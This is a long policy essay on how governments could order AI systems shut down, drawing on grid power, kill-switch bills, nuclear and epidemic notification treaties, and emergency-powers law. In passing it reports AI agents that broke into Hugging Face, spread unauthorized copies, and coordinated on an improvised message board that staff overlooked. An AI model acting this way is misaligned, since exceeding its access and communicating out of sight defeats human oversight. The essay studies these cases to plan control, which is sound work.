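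These events are good evidence that backup systems start automatically. They are weaker evidence of how long a data center could run without the grid, because nobody was trying to keep it disconnected. But according to the National Laboratory of the Rockies, many sites stay on backup power until someone resets the equipment by hand, so they must be built to run on it for more than a few minutes. The July 2026 event also suggests that the grid could withstand the sudden loss of one data center, although cutting off a very large one might cause its neighbors to disconnect too.

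Cutting off grid power, the last enforcement step, may not shut down a data center that has backup generators. Officials would take this step only if the operator had failed to shut the site down, and that operator could also leave the generators running. Somebody would then have to enter the building or stop the fuel deliveries. A grid cutoff might still put pressure on the operator, but it can't replace an order that police or marshals are ready to enforce at the site.

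New data centers may not use the grid at all. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) cites a report that Amazon is developing a gas-powered, off-grid data center in West Texas with a capacity of 7,600 megawatts, twice the load that switched over in July. Microsoft is developing a smaller one nearby with Chevron. No utility could disconnect either one, and the Texas equipment rule would be of little use.

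Regulators are currently working on how to keep data centers connected to the grid, rather than how to shut them down. In July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC, the body that sets grid reliability standards, to submit the first enforceable rules for large computing sites by December 31. Rules on how well data centers must tolerate voltage dips, meant to keep them connected during minor faults, should follow in 2027. E&E News' *AI power demand creates 'high likelihood, high impact' grid risks* reports that some sites do not give grid operators adequate information about their shifts to backup power. NERC wants better reporting for the sake of grid reliability, but it would also help in an AI emergency.

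### How much the bills say about carrying out an order

Colgan and colleagues are too harsh on current proposals in cases where the developer runs its own model. The AI Kill Switch Act's duty to maintain a shutdown capability concerns implementation, and California's plan adds outside checks of a company's containment protocols before an emergency. The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on September 15, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards and guidelines for controlling AI agents (McEachran, 2026, *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*).

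Such a requirement would help even a developer that wants to cooperate. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single place to shut them off. OpenAI owned the models that attacked Hugging Face and had strong reasons to act quickly, but it was still finding a related copy nine days after it learned of its role in the attack. A company that had practiced finding all copies of its models would presumably have been faster.

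The criticism is much stronger for the Brown example. The AI Kill Switch Act would probably cover the developer, but the developer could not stop the agent. The company that could stop the agent is mid-sized and would probably fall below the bill's revenue threshold of $500 million. The data center's operator, which could also stop it, rents out space and does not offer the AI system to anyone. The Homeland Security Secretary could therefore have full authority to issue a shutdown order but nobody suitable to send it to.

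Congress could fix much of this without changing electricity law. It could let an emergency order bind both the company running the system, regardless of its revenue, and the operator of the building. Developers could also write into their licenses a 24-hour contact and a duty to shut the system down on a lawful order. Some customers would object to giving a supplier that much control, but this duty demands less of them than letting the developer shut the system down remotely. A developer, a customer and a data center operator could test the arrangement with an exercise modeled on the federal ones at nuclear plants. They could rehearse stopping one unimportant service and record how long it took to reach each person.

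### What stops working along with the model

Shutting down a model that a criminal has misused also cuts off legitimate users, such as a hospital that uses it to summarize patient records. Cutting power to a colocation data center is even less targeted, because other customers in the building may lose their servers without having used the model. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that government, defense and infrastructure operators are adopting AI so quickly that an interruption at a data center could put vital national functions at risk.

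The government would be one of the customers. In June 2026 the Justice Department intervened on xAI's side in a lawsuit over the gas turbines at one of its data centers. *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the Defense Department called the site critical to national security and revealed that the military had used xAI's Grok model to fire thousands of missiles in the Iran war. Officials deciding whether to shut down such a system would have to consider how their own forces would operate without it.

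*The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a forum post, compares a possible AI crisis with the July 2024 outage, when a flawed update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and financial institutions. The comparison is useful for planning the first day of a shutdown. After that, a shutdown order could be harder to plan around than a faulty update, because it lasts until officials are satisfied, and customers can't know when that will be. Fable 5 was offline for nearly three weeks in June.

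Most published continuity planning is advice to businesses. Gartner's *U.S. Export Control Restrictions on Anthropic Test Boards' Sovereign Strategy* calls reliance on a single model "a fatal liability" and tells companies to pay for minimum backup options now. TechTarget suggests that companies' contracts with AI suppliers cover the possibility of an intervention. The advice is sensible, although a consultancy has something to gain from alarming its clients. Published plans for hospitals or utilities that lose a model are much harder to find. Hospitals have procedures for working on paper when their records system fails, but those procedures depend on staff who still know how to do the work.

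The wrong kind of backup can also undermine a shutdown. A-Team Insight notes that financial firms design their systems to survive the loss of a data center. If one in Britain goes offline, traffic may move to another region and queued tasks may continue. The backup for an essential service should therefore be a different model or a manual procedure, because a second copy of the same model would either keep running despite the order or go offline too.

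Spending on backups, such as a hospital's fallback procedures, helps make a shutdown order usable. Good backups also make it reasonable to act on weaker evidence. In the earlier example, the threshold for acting first was 10 percent. Backups that halved the cost of any shutdown, from $20 million an hour to $10 million, would lower that threshold to 5 percent.

### Models that people have already downloaded

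The developer of an open-weight model cannot shut down copies that other people run on their own computers. Removing the files from the original website prevents some new downloads, but anyone who already has a copy can keep using it and share it again. Car recalls rely on owners who want their brakes fixed, but someone using an AI model to attack a hospital has no reason to comply with a request to delete it.

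NEPIC, a British industry group, explains in *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* why remote switches are a poor solution. A switch on a customer's own machine must be able to receive the command, and it works only if the customer does not remove it. PC Gamer's *AI kill switches have been proposed by several academic institutions* reports that executives from Microsoft and Meta avoided the question when a House of Lords committee asked whether a company could recall an unsafe model.

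Officials could still act against particular copies of an open-weight model. A large model needs expensive hardware, so many users rent computing power from cloud providers, which can close their accounts. A court could order a company known to use the model to stop, and most companies would obey. But these measures would reach only the copies that somebody had found, and a small model on a laptop could easily go unnoticed. Once the developer publishes the model, it can no longer control every copy, so any test for dangerous capabilities has to come before publication.

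## International declarations: nuclear accidents, epidemics and AI

Radioactive fallout, viruses and AI models all cross borders, but an official who can order a shutdown can usually do so in only one country. Other countries need to hear about the danger early enough to protect themselves. Governments have set up one warning system for nuclear accidents and another for epidemics. A state that joins either system promises to report certain dangers to an international body, which has almost no power to make the state do anything else.

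### Chernobyl and the 1986 conventions

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1:23 a.m. on April 26, 1986. Soviet officials evacuated the nearby city of Pripyat the next afternoon but did not warn other governments. On the morning of April 28, a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 km away. The staff first suspected a leak at their own plant. When Swedish diplomats asked Moscow about an accident, officials there denied knowing of one. Soviet television announced the accident that evening, almost three days after the explosion. Other countries lost time when simple precautions, such as keeping cows off contaminated grass, would have helped most.

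No general treaty had required the Soviet Union to warn anyone about the Chernobyl accident. Within five months, governments wrote one through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes the safe and peaceful use of nuclear energy. According to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), they adopted it at a special session on September 24–26, and it took effect on October 27. Only three states had to consent for it to take effect, and United Nations treaty records show that Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway did so on September 26. According to the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), governments adopted a second treaty at the same session, on how countries ask for and give help.

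The negotiators could build on voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had published on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, though few governments had taken much notice of them. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, also called for an international warning system in a speech on May 14, even though his country had the most to be embarrassed about.

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) covers any nuclear reactor "wherever located", as well as fuel plants, waste sites, transport, and radioactive materials for medicine, industry and spacecraft. After an accident, a state must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and any country that may be affected what happened, when and where. It must then pass on what it knows about the cause, the size of the release, the weather and the steps it has taken to protect people. States may report accidents with nuclear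 weapons but don't have to.

The treaty now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, but the duty to notify has two weaknesses. States must report "forthwith", but the treaty sets no deadline in hours. And a state must report an accident only if radioactive material could cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety, which the state judges for itself. Under these terms, a Soviet official who sincerely thought the fallout would stay local could have kept quiet for a while and argued that this was lawful.

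The IAEA passes on what states report. It cannot inspect a damaged reactor without an invitation, order an operator to shut one down or punish a government that does not report an accident. Under the assistance treaty, the country that asks for help remains in charge on its own territory, and other countries decide what help they can spare. Governments that share information may still disagree about how to respond, as the different American and Japanese evacuation distances at Fukushima showed.

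### Four questions about an outbreak

The epidemic system has firmer deadlines and adds a formal declaration. It is based on the International Health Regulations, which are legally binding rules with 197 parties. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, administers them.

WHO's *Reporting events* explains that a country should assess a worrying event within 48 hours by asking whether it could seriously harm public health, whether it is unusual, whether it could well spread to other countries, and whether other governments are likely to restrict travel or trade because of it. If at least two of the four answers are yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours. According to the flowchart in *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events*, a country must report even a single case of smallpox, polio from wild virus, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza,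 without going through the four questions.

The 2026 Ebola epidemic is a good case for trying out the questions. It began in Ituri, a province in the northeast of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and Bundibugyo, a rare species of the virus, caused it. The table applies the test to the evidence in WHO's May 17 statement, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

| Question | Answer | Evidence by mid-May |
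|---|---|---|
| Serious impact? | Yes | 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, with no approved vaccine or treatment |
| Unusual or unexpected? | Yes | Clusters of deaths in several districts, and at least four deaths among health workers |
| Risk of international spread? | Yes | Two infected travelers in Kampala, Uganda's capital, with no apparent link to each other |
| Risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Probably | Governments had restricted travel in earlier Ebola outbreaks |

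Two yes answers would have been enough, and the first two questions can be answered without a laboratory result. A hospital that lost several staff members to an unexplained fever could have triggered the test before anyone knew the cause. But someone has to notice the pattern first, and the 24-hour deadline does not address delays in noticing it. WHO (2026) reports that the presumed first patient fell ill on April 25 and that a laboratory confirmed the virus on May 14. (It calls this a four-week gap, though the dates are 19 days apart.) Other infections with similar symptoms were circulating, and health workers did not suspect Ebola.

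WHO also doesn't have to wait for the country to report. It can act on news articles or tips from other sources. When it asks the country for confirmation, the country must send a first reply within 24 hours. If the government refuses to cooperate and the danger is large enough, WHO should share what it knows with other countries. The 1986 nuclear treaty has no equivalent provisions and in practice relied on neighboring countries having radiation monitors.

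### Declaring an emergency

WHO's Director-General decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern", an extraordinary event that threatens other countries and may need a coordinated response. The Director-General first consults the government concerned. If the two agree, an Emergency Committee of outside experts advises on temporary recommendations. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether to declare an emergency. The Director-General makes the decision in either case, and the affected country cannot veto it.

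In May 2026, the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared the Ebola emergency only three days after the laboratory result, having consulted Congo and Uganda. The committee first met on May 19, and on May 22 it recommended that the two governments trace contacts, isolate patients and set up emergency operations centers. Temporary recommendations are not binding and lapse after three months unless WHO renews them.

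WHO asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, later identified as COVID-19, on January 1, 2020. China replied on January 3, later than the rules allow. The Emergency Committee met on January 22 and 23 but could not agree on whether the outbreak was an international emergency. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare one until the committee met again on January 30. An independent panel that reviewed the response at the request of WHO's members concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for a declaration by January 22.

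The panel was at least as critical of the response to the declaration, because most governments spent February waiting to see what would happen. This seems the more important failure, because an earlier declaration would have gained about eight days, while many countries lost several weeks after it was made. Governments seemed to react more strongly on March 11, when Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic, although that word had no legal effect. WHO's *Six years after COVID-19’s global alarm* (2026) describes the January declaration as the highest alarm then available under international law. The declaration stayed in force until May 2023.

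In June 2024, WHO's members added a higher level of international emergency, the "pandemic emergency". It applies to a communicable disease that is spreading widely across several countries, overwhelming their health systems and disrupting their societies or economies, or is at high risk of doing so. The disease must also require fast, coordinated international action. The new level took effect on September 19, 2025. In May 2026, WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus found that the Ebola epidemic did not meet the definition.

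The members rejected another proposal, for an "early action alert" below the level of an international emergency. Such an alert might have been more useful in January 2020, because a divided committee could have issued a warning without settling whether the emergency had begun.

Eleven countries rejected the 2024 changes. Seven of them (Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines) said they needed their parliaments' approval first and may join later. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States appear to have objected mainly on grounds of national sovereignty. The United States rejected the changes in July 2025 (Reuters, carried by RNZ, 2025). Tedros replied that the rejection was based on "inaccuracies" and that the United States had helped to negotiate the text, according to Health Policy Watch's *US rejection of international rules on health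 threats is based on inaccuracies*. The sovereignty objection is hard to reconcile with governments' freedom to ignore WHO's recommendations. But if WHO declared a pandemic emergency now, its legal meaning for the countries that rejected the changes would be unclear.

### Whether a crisis could produce an AI agreement

No comparable treaty obliges a government to warn others about a dangerous AI system. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that one is unlikely until something goes badly wrong. They see little reason for the United States to accept international limits on an industry it can regulate at home. They think China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights. Smaller countries worry more about getting access to AI than about restricting it.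 A serious accident could change all of these positions by making inaction worse than an agreement.

They caution that crises are not desirable and don't reliably lead to good rules. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter capital rules for banks and the creation of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators. The 2017 WannaCry cyberattack led to stronger national cybersecurity agencies. Their cautionary example is COVID-19, when governments largely improvised a disjointed response. They conclude that countries do better after a crisis if the institutions, experts and monitoring already exist, and that the opportunity passes as attention moves on.

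Chernobyl is one of their main precedents, but it supports a narrower claim than theirs. After the accident, governments quickly agreed to warn and help each other, but they gave the IAEA no authority over reactors. A general treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants came only in 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports. If AI follows the same path, a disaster might lead within months to a duty to notify other countries, without changing who controls the technology. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face was probably too small to test the theory, since nobody died and the best-known responses came from American legislators and officials.

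### Drafts, experts and telephone lines

Chatham House recommends that governments draft agreements before a crisis, so that they don't have to negotiate from scratch during one. Negotiators would settle the main obligations and definitions but keep the text modular, so that they could adapt it to a financial failure or a biological weapon. Crossing an agreed "red line" would trigger specific steps, such as reporting that someone had used AI to design a pathogen. The hardest questions, about enforcement and who pays, could wait until the treaty came into force.

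The paper's example is a 2016 agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a family of powerful greenhouse gases. An American-led draft had been ready for years before other countries supported it. No sudden disaster changed their minds, so the example shows only that a draft can be kept until countries are ready to accept it. The IAEA's guidelines of 1984 and 1985 are a better example of preparing for a crisis. They were already written when Chernobyl exploded, and the new treaties came before delegates five months later.

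Putting off enforcement makes a treaty easier to draft, but in an emergency the United States and China would face the questions they had avoided, with less time and more suspicion. A treaty that required countries to shut down models could not survive this, though a notification treaty probably could because it needs so little enforcement.

The other proposals depend less on treaties. Experts at national AI safety institutes already test models together, and regular technical exchanges would let them compare evidence in a crisis even when their governments were at odds. Political leaders would have back-channels, like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. Companies, which hold most of the information about failures, would share it with governments.

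Chatham House also proposes emergency teams for AI, made up of technical experts from several countries. The teams would help diagnose an incident, stop it from getting worse and coordinate the response, much as WHO sends specialists to an outbreak. The international network of AI safety institutes would host the teams under an expanded mandate, because creating a new organization seems infeasible for now. The first teams would come from allied countries that already share intelligence.

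A team of American, British and Japanese experts is a realistic place to start, but it leaves out the relationship that matters most, between the United States and China. The team would not get into a Chinese laboratory, nor would Chinese experts get into one in California. The hotline would do more than the team in an accident that involved both powers, because the Cold War hotline it is modeled on was useful due to the two sides being enemies.

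### What an alarm can do without the power to compel

Neither the IAEA nor WHO can make a government act, which is the obvious objection to copying either system. Congo's Ebola epidemic partly supports this objection. According to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), the country had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths by November 17, six months after a prompt declaration. In late November, Xinhua reported more than 12,000 cases and more than 5,900 deaths. Fighting has kept health workers out of affected areas, and no declaration could fix that. Of the 720 deaths in the three weeks before November 17, 452 happened outside treatment centers.

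Defenders of the system reply that an international declaration changes what states do, even when it cannot compel them. Uganda is their best evidence from the same epidemic. As of late August, it had had no new cases since July 16, and WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) praised its government for quickly controlling the disease. But Uganda had fought Ebola before and found its first case before the declaration, so it might have done nearly as well without one. In the United States, the health secretary declared a COVID-19 emergency a day after WHO did, but the president's declaration came six weeks later.

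On this evidence, an international declaration mostly helps governments that are already able and willing to respond. It does little for a government that has lost control of its territory, and it can't make one that prefers to wait act sooner. A declaration about AI could still be of some use because, although only a few countries can stop a frontier model at its source, any country can warn its hospitals, limit access to a service or prepare to work without it.

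The earlier example of the payments company shows how such a duty might work. Suppose governments adapted WHO's four questions, and the company found unauthorized copies of its agents on Monday. The impact would not yet be serious, because nobody would have lost money. But the event would be unusual, and the copies could spread abroad if some customers were there. Those two yes answers would require a notification before any harm occurred, which is better than most reporting rules that governments have adopted so far. But WHO's timetable would be too slow. It allows 48 hours to assess an event and another 24 to report it, so other countries might not hear until Thursday, the day after officials in the company's own country decided on a shutdown.

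A government would also have reasons to stay silent, since reporting a dangerous model risks driving foreign customers away from one of its largest companies. Countries that report Ebola similarly risk losing tourists and trade, which is why WHO tells other countries not to close their borders. Neighbors can detect fallout with their own instruments, but Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had broken in. An AI body would therefore need WHO's right to act on outside reports and demand an answer, and to be able to tell other countries if the government did not answer.

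The duty to warn other governments should cover shutdowns as well as accidents. When the Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, customers around the world lost access within hours, and no treaty required the United States to warn their governments. Washington might accept a rule on shutdowns more readily than one on accidents, because it would not have to admit that an American company had lost control of anything.

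## Who should hold authority: the cases compared

The table compares nine of the cases. It includes Ebola, although an epidemic has no operator in the usual sense, because Ebola is the clearest recent example of an international declaration.

| Case | What triggered action | Who declared or decided | Who could compel the operator | Who could review it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | A radiation monitor inside the plant | The utility declared an emergency; the governor advised some residents to leave | NRC, through the license | Nobody at the time; a presidential commission afterwards | The governor lifted the advice after ten days |
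| Shoreham, from 1983 | A county's refusal to plan an evacuation | Nobody declared an emergency | NRC, through the license; New York State, through its power over rates and ownership | Federal courts | The company agreed to give up the plant |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Possible loss of cooling water to two reactors | The prime minister | The prime minister and the industry minister | Nobody at the time; several investigations afterwards | No expiry date; the prime minister decides |
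| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Scientists' judgment of a possible risk | Berg's committee, by open letter | Nobody | Scientists at the Asilomar conference | The conference ended the pause for most experiments |
| Cambridge, 1976–77 | Harvard's plan for a laboratory | The city council | Nobody, until the 1977 ordinance | A citizen board, which could only advise | Permanent rules replaced the moratorium |
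| Gain-of-function research, 2025–26 | No single event | The president, by executive order | Funding agencies, for work they paid for | Doubtful, since the order creates no enforceable rights | A funding ban replaced the suspension |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Amazon's report of a jailbreak | The Commerce Secretary, by letter | Commerce | Courts, on narrow grounds | Negotiation, after 18 days |
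| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Hugging Face's own monitoring | Nobody | Nobody quickly | No order to review | Hugging Face shut the agents out |
| Ebola, 2026 | Laboratory confirmation of the virus | WHO's Director-General | National governments only | An expert committee, which advises | Still under way in late November |

Fukushima was the only case in which an emergency declaration gave anyone power over the operator. In the other cases, officials could stop an activity only if they had a license, grant or export rule that also applied outside emergencies. Otherwise, they had to ask those involved to stop. An emergency declaration for AI would add little unless somebody also had a power like the one that licensing gives the NRC, yet much of the public argument is about who may declare the emergency.

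No court order ended any of the nine. Judges decided several disputes over Shoreham, mostly in the company's favor, and the plant closed anyway.

Measures ended more predictably when someone had to act to extend them. The Cambridge council set its moratorium for three months and had to vote to extend it. In the 2025 suspension of virus research, officials had a deadline for writing a new policy, but the suspension continued when they missed it.

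In both AI cases, an outsider raised the alarm. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak, and Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI knew about it. At the nuclear plants, the operator usually knew first. These are only two AI cases, but they are a reason to take reports from people other than the developer.

### Companies and regulators

A company usually knows its own system best and can stop it soonest. The best example in favor of leaving the decision with the company is Masao Yoshida, the Fukushima superintendent who kept pumping seawater while officials in Tokyo debated it. The best counterexample is OpenAI, where staff saw agents using an improvised message board in late May but the tests continued until July.

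Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, doubts that companies would use an off switch even if it were trivial to build. He told Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), that "the incentives are just not aligned", because a shutdown is expensive and helps competitors. Not all developers ask to make the final decision. Rozenshtein recounts that, days before the June letter, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found its risks unacceptable.

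The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* treats it as settled that the government, not companies, will decide which models are too dangerous. That seems right for the final decision, since Anthropic complied with the June letter within hours. It is less true of the first hours of an accident, when officials may not know anything is wrong.

A specialist regulator can combine technical knowledge with legal power, but if it can't answer technical questions, politicians have to improvise. The NRC used an ordinary licensing order to keep the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island shut for six years. But Japan's regulator in 2011 belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and its deputy head could not tell the prime minister whether it was safe to cool the reactors with seawater.

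The United States has no AI regulator, and the nearest equivalent is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the center has done more than 40 evaluations but has a staff of roughly 30 and has received only about $30 million in total since 2024. The Commerce Secretary, who signed the June letter, can dismiss the center's leaders at will. The center would need more people and more independence before anyone could rely on it to settle a dispute like the one over Fable 5.

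### Emergency agencies, presidents and governors

Emergency agencies know who depends on a service and how to warn them, which neither a developer nor a model tester is likely to know. FEMA's experience moving supplies was a good reason to bring it into the COVID-19 response, although the change of lead agency confused state officials. Emergency agencies are much less suited to judging whether a model is dangerous, so they should manage the consequences of a shutdown and leave that judgment to somebody else. CISA, for example, would depend on other people's tests to give orders under the AI Kill Switch Act.

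A president can direct every federal agency at once and answers to the whole country. The most useful presidential action in these cases was a modest one by Jimmy Carter, who sent Harold Denton to Three Mile Island and improved communications without declaring an emergency.

The June withdrawal is the strongest evidence against leaving the decision to a president and cabinet. According to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models in February 2026, and the Pentagon then labeled the company a supply chain risk, the first American company so labeled. The think tank CEPA says both the American and British governments had reviewed Fable 5 before its release. Officials may have been right about the jailbreak, but people outside the administration cannot tell whether officials acted because of the danger or because of their dispute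 with Anthropic, and would have the same doubt about the next order.

Londono (2026) makes a broader complaint in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Londono argues that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and that this endangers constitutionally protected expression.

Governor Richard Thornburgh did better than federal officials at Three Mile Island. He could consult the state's own radiation expert, and he declined to order the evacuation that the NRC had recommended based on a misread measurement. Shoreham weakens the case for giving authority to governors and counties, because Suffolk County and Governor Cuomo used their role in emergency planning to help stop a plant that met federal safety requirements. A governor with power over AI companies could similarly obstruct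 a company that met federal safety requirements.

Cambridge is a better argument for local government. The council asked residents with no stake in the research for advice, got a usable answer and wrote it into law. But the laboratory and most of the people at risk from it were in the same city, which is rarely the case with an AI model.

### Legislatures, courts and international bodies

Legislatures are slow, but they can decide in advance what officials may do. They are poor at taking a power back, as Congress found with the border wall emergency.

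Courts can make officials show their evidence, and they struck down the emergency tariffs, but the dispute over Fable 5 ended before a judge could rule. A small firm may also go out of business before it can win such a case. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued, told the court that losing access to the model was eroding its viability as a business, according to Rasser.

An international body is the only candidate that can represent people in every affected country. The best argument for such a body is WHO's prompt declaration of an Ebola emergency. But most governments were slow to act after WHO declared an emergency over COVID-19, which is the best reason not to rely on one. An international body for AI with the same powers could warn other countries, but it could not force anyone in California or Beijing to shut down a system.

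### Emergency powers before an emergency

Some of the sharpest disagreement is about emergency powers in general. Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, warns that fear of an AI catastrophe could make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke these powers before any emergency has happened. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that proposals for kill switches leave it "dangerously unclear" who would use them, on what, and when.

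Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, defines an emergency as a sudden, unexpected crisis that requires immediate action. Presidents had long used emergency declarations routinely to impose economic sanctions. Apart from these, Goitein counts only five national emergency declarations before 2019, all of which followed sudden events such as the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina.

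When Trump declared the border wall emergency in 2019, he said publicly, "I didn't need to do this." In 2022 Biden tried to cancel student debt using an emergency power, but the Supreme Court blocked the plan. Trump then declared nine national emergencies in the first eight months of his second term, compared with 11 in Biden's four years. Goitein considers none of the nine a necessary response to a true emergency.

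Goitein works at the Brennan Center, but people with quite different politics agree. Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin, writing for a Cato handbook, conclude that many emergency powers have become "near-blank checks" (Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026)). An essay on the legal blog Balkinization (2023), based on case studies from the early 1980s, finds that emergency measures tend to long outlast the threat.

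By contrast, Chachko and Linos (2024), in *Emergency Powers for Good*, think a few emergency measures meant to change things permanently are legitimate. Such measures can't pass the test that courts and scholars usually apply, which is whether a measure is necessary and proportionate to getting life back to normal. In place of proportionality, the two law professors would require agreement across party lines and a strict check that the measure does not fall hardest on vulnerable groups. The crisis would still have to be severe and the measure limited in time.

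*Emergency Powers Beyond National Security* concludes that the border wall and the student debt plan both fail this test. Of the American examples it examines, only President George W. Bush's 2008 rescue of the car industry passes.

Two critics at a libertarian foundation reply that a crisis can itself create agreement, because frightened people rally around a leader and opponents keep quiet to avoid looking disloyal. Schmidt and Kimbrell also point out in *Unlawful Actions for Good* that the Senate had already voted down a car industry rescue when Bush paid for one with money Congress had provided for financial institutions. If this case meets the test of broad agreement, the test is not very strict.

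Chachko and Linos answer that the check for discrimination and the time limit guard against agreement driven by fear. These safeguards only partly work. The discrimination check would catch a measure aimed at an unpopular minority, but not a mistake that nearly everyone shares, and it is hard to see how a time limit would help when a measure is meant to last. Agreement driven by fear is a real risk for AI. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September 2026 poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development to pause.

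The older test of necessity and proportion fits a temporary shutdown well, because taking one model offline for a week is meant to restore normal conditions. Officials don't need Chachko and Linos's new theory for that, but it would matter if a president tried to use an emergency to impose a permanent licensing system or a ban.

On December 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI is a national emergency. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) explains that his statement had no legal effect because only the president can declare a national emergency. Sanders was calling on Congress to act. A bill he wrote with Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, but it had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats will control both chambers.

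Even a president who agreed with Sanders would gain little from an emergency declaration. Goitein counts 137 powers that a declaration unlocks (Elsea and colleagues earlier counted 117), and Congress wrote none of them to stop an AI laboratory. One of the broadest, over communications facilities, requires a proclamation of war or a threat of war, as Gene Healy of Cato told a Senate committee in *Restoring Congressional Oversight over Emergency Powers* (2024). Sanders is therefore right to go through Congress, whatever one thinks of his bill. That route may be slow, because Trump promised before the midterms to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost (Giella, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026).

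Goitein's definition also suggests an answer to Frazier. Congress gives presidents emergency powers partly because it can't foresee every crisis. But it is already debating AI accidents in some detail, so it can write an ordinary law that states the warning signs and what officials may do about them, as governments eventually did for reactors. An official who acted on a written warning sign would not be inventing an emergency. Frazier's objection would still stand, however, if the law's trigger were as loose as an "unusual and extraordinary threat", the phrase in the sanctions law.

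### Time limits, in Washington and in the states

Most reformers want emergency powers to expire quickly. Healy would have a president's declaration lapse within weeks unless Congress approved it. The ARTICLE ONE Act would have set the limit at 30 days, but it did not become law. House and Senate committees approved the bill in December 2024 with one vote against, according to Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers*.

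Many states have further limited their governors' emergency powers since the COVID-19 pandemic. *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* (Schwab, 2026) counts fifteen states whose legislatures passed such limits, plus Michigan, where a court imposed them. Together, these sixteen states have about 43 percent of the country's population. Some emergency declarations now expire after as little as ten days, and some states forbid governors to close businesses in an emergency. Pennsylvania, where Thornburgh had handled Three Mile Island, went furthest by amending its constitution.

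Schwab, a former general counsel of Pennsylvania, thinks this was a mistake. In one of the article's examples, tornadoes hit Kentucky and a dam fails. The governor's declaration lapses after 30 days unless the part-time legislature returns to extend it, and federal aid may stall if the legislature doesn't act. Schwab calls limits like this "structural disablements" because they weaken the emergency response. The alternative is "principled constraints", such as legislative sessions that begin automatically in an emergency, more reporting, and a power to change particular orders while the declaration stays in force.

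Healy and Schwab seem to disagree about time limits mostly because they are discussing different emergency measures. Rebuilding after a tornado takes months, so a 30-day limit can cut off help that people still need. A shutdown order is much more likely to need review after 30 days. Automatic expiry is therefore a good rule for an order to stop an AI model, but it works less well for the disaster aid that might follow.

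### Where the positions part

Disagreements about who should decide often start with disagreements about who knows enough. Yoshida's decision to keep injecting seawater supports giving authority to the operator. The case of OpenAI's message board supports giving it to somebody outside, because the people who saw the board did not understand what it meant. In practice, the knowledge will be scattered. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and colleagues, 2026) lists what an official would need to find out before giving an order: where the incident comes from, the least disruptive way to stop it, who controls that way, how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. The developer may be able to answer only some of these questions.

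How fast the harm grows matters just as much. The core at Three Mile Island lost most of its water cover within three hours. The attack on Hugging Face took a weekend. Most of the experiments that Berg's committee postponed in 1974 had not begun, so months of argument did little harm. People who expect AI accidents to resemble the first two cases will want an official who can act alone, while those who expect something like the third will want a hearing first. The comparison of hourly costs in the discussion of California's plan can help them choose, but only once they agree on how fast the harm would grow.

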